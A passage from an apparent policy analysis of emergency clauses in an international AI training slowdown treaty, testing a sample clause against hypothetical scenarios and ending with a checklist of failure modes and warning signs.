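On day 5 the director asks for 30 days of wider inspections at every data centre in the country, citing the poor records and a password leak at the same company. Such powers can be very intrusive. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, describes inspectors who would work alongside a laboratory's staff, question them and have access to its research projects. The panel can't approve the request, because the power indicator was never met, the chips have been accounted for, and a password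 leak isn't one of the two indicators. The emergency measures end on day 7.

If the director could judge the emergency alone, the password leak would be enough to continue it, and after that some other lapse.

The sample clause still has two weaknesses. It let the director keep the freeze for four days after the chips turned up, so a drafter should add that a measure ends as soon as the panel accepts an explanation. The second weakness is more serious. A gap of 17 chips is only 0.017 percent of this site's stock, so clerical errors could easily produce a new one every week, and each would justify another seven days. The 90-day cap would stop this in the thirteenth week, but the director could then do the same at another site. A higher threshold for large sites would reduce the problem but let thieves take more chips undetected. At a threshold of 0.1 percent, someone could take 99 chips from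 this site without setting off the indicator and reach the training limit in about 116 days.

### Changing one part at a time

| Change | Real run | Invented run | Stretched incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either indicator is enough for a full term | Works better if the chip evidence is slow | Breaks | Breaks if the panel votes before day 3 |
| Governments decide without the panel | Breaks if the outsider has enough friends | Breaks if the president has enough allies | Breaks if most governments distrust the inspected country |
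| No cap on total days | Works better, because the override can continue past day 89 | A successful liar keeps the model in use for longer | Breaks |

If the clause required only a single indicator, the president could put an override to a vote with just the photograph and the outsider's refusal. Nobody would have to look for the chips, so nobody would discover that they were in her own data centres. The panel could still reject the override, but its members would be relying on their instincts about the photograph.

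*A political declarer* does the most damage, because it can lead to the wrong result in all three cases. Governments could read the same evidence as the panel and still vote with their allies. Under the sample clause, they can block an override, but they can't approve one unless the panel has confirmed the facts.

Without a cap, the director could use each week's clerical errors to keep inspectors at the same data centre indefinitely. A drafter who worries more about outsiders than about abuse might still reasonably raise the cap on overrides to 120 days.

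### A checklist for any draft clause

The table lists ways a crisis clause can fail and the warning sign for each. Several of these signs appear in Scher and colleagues' draft, so finding one in a clause doesn't show that its drafters acted in bad faith.

| Failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the emergency | The trigger is a phrase such as "security risk", with no event that outsiders can check |
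| One mistake sets off every indicator | The indicators rely on the same agency, photograph or estimate |
| The declarer stands to gain | The state or enforcer that would receive the power has a vote, or can block appointments to the panel |
| The accused blocks the response | An inspection needs the consent of the state under suspicion |
| Weak evidence leads to drastic action | The same standard of proof applies to an inspection, an override and a military strike |
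| The measure doesn't fit the danger | A state resumes training over a threat that it could meet by cutting off chips, or inspectors search sites unrelated to the declared cause |
| The response comes too late | The deadlines add up to more days than a prohibited run would take |
| The emergency never ends | The power continues until somebody votes to stop it, or the declaring body can renew it without new evidence |
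| The same emergency starts again | A new declaration, purpose or legal basis resets the count of days |
| The state keeps what it gained | The clause sets a date for training to stop but has no rule for the finished model |
| A state avoids the clause altogether | Another article lets it judge its own security needs or suspend inspections |
| Nobody answers for a false alarm | The audit has no deadline, no access to secret evidence or no penalty |
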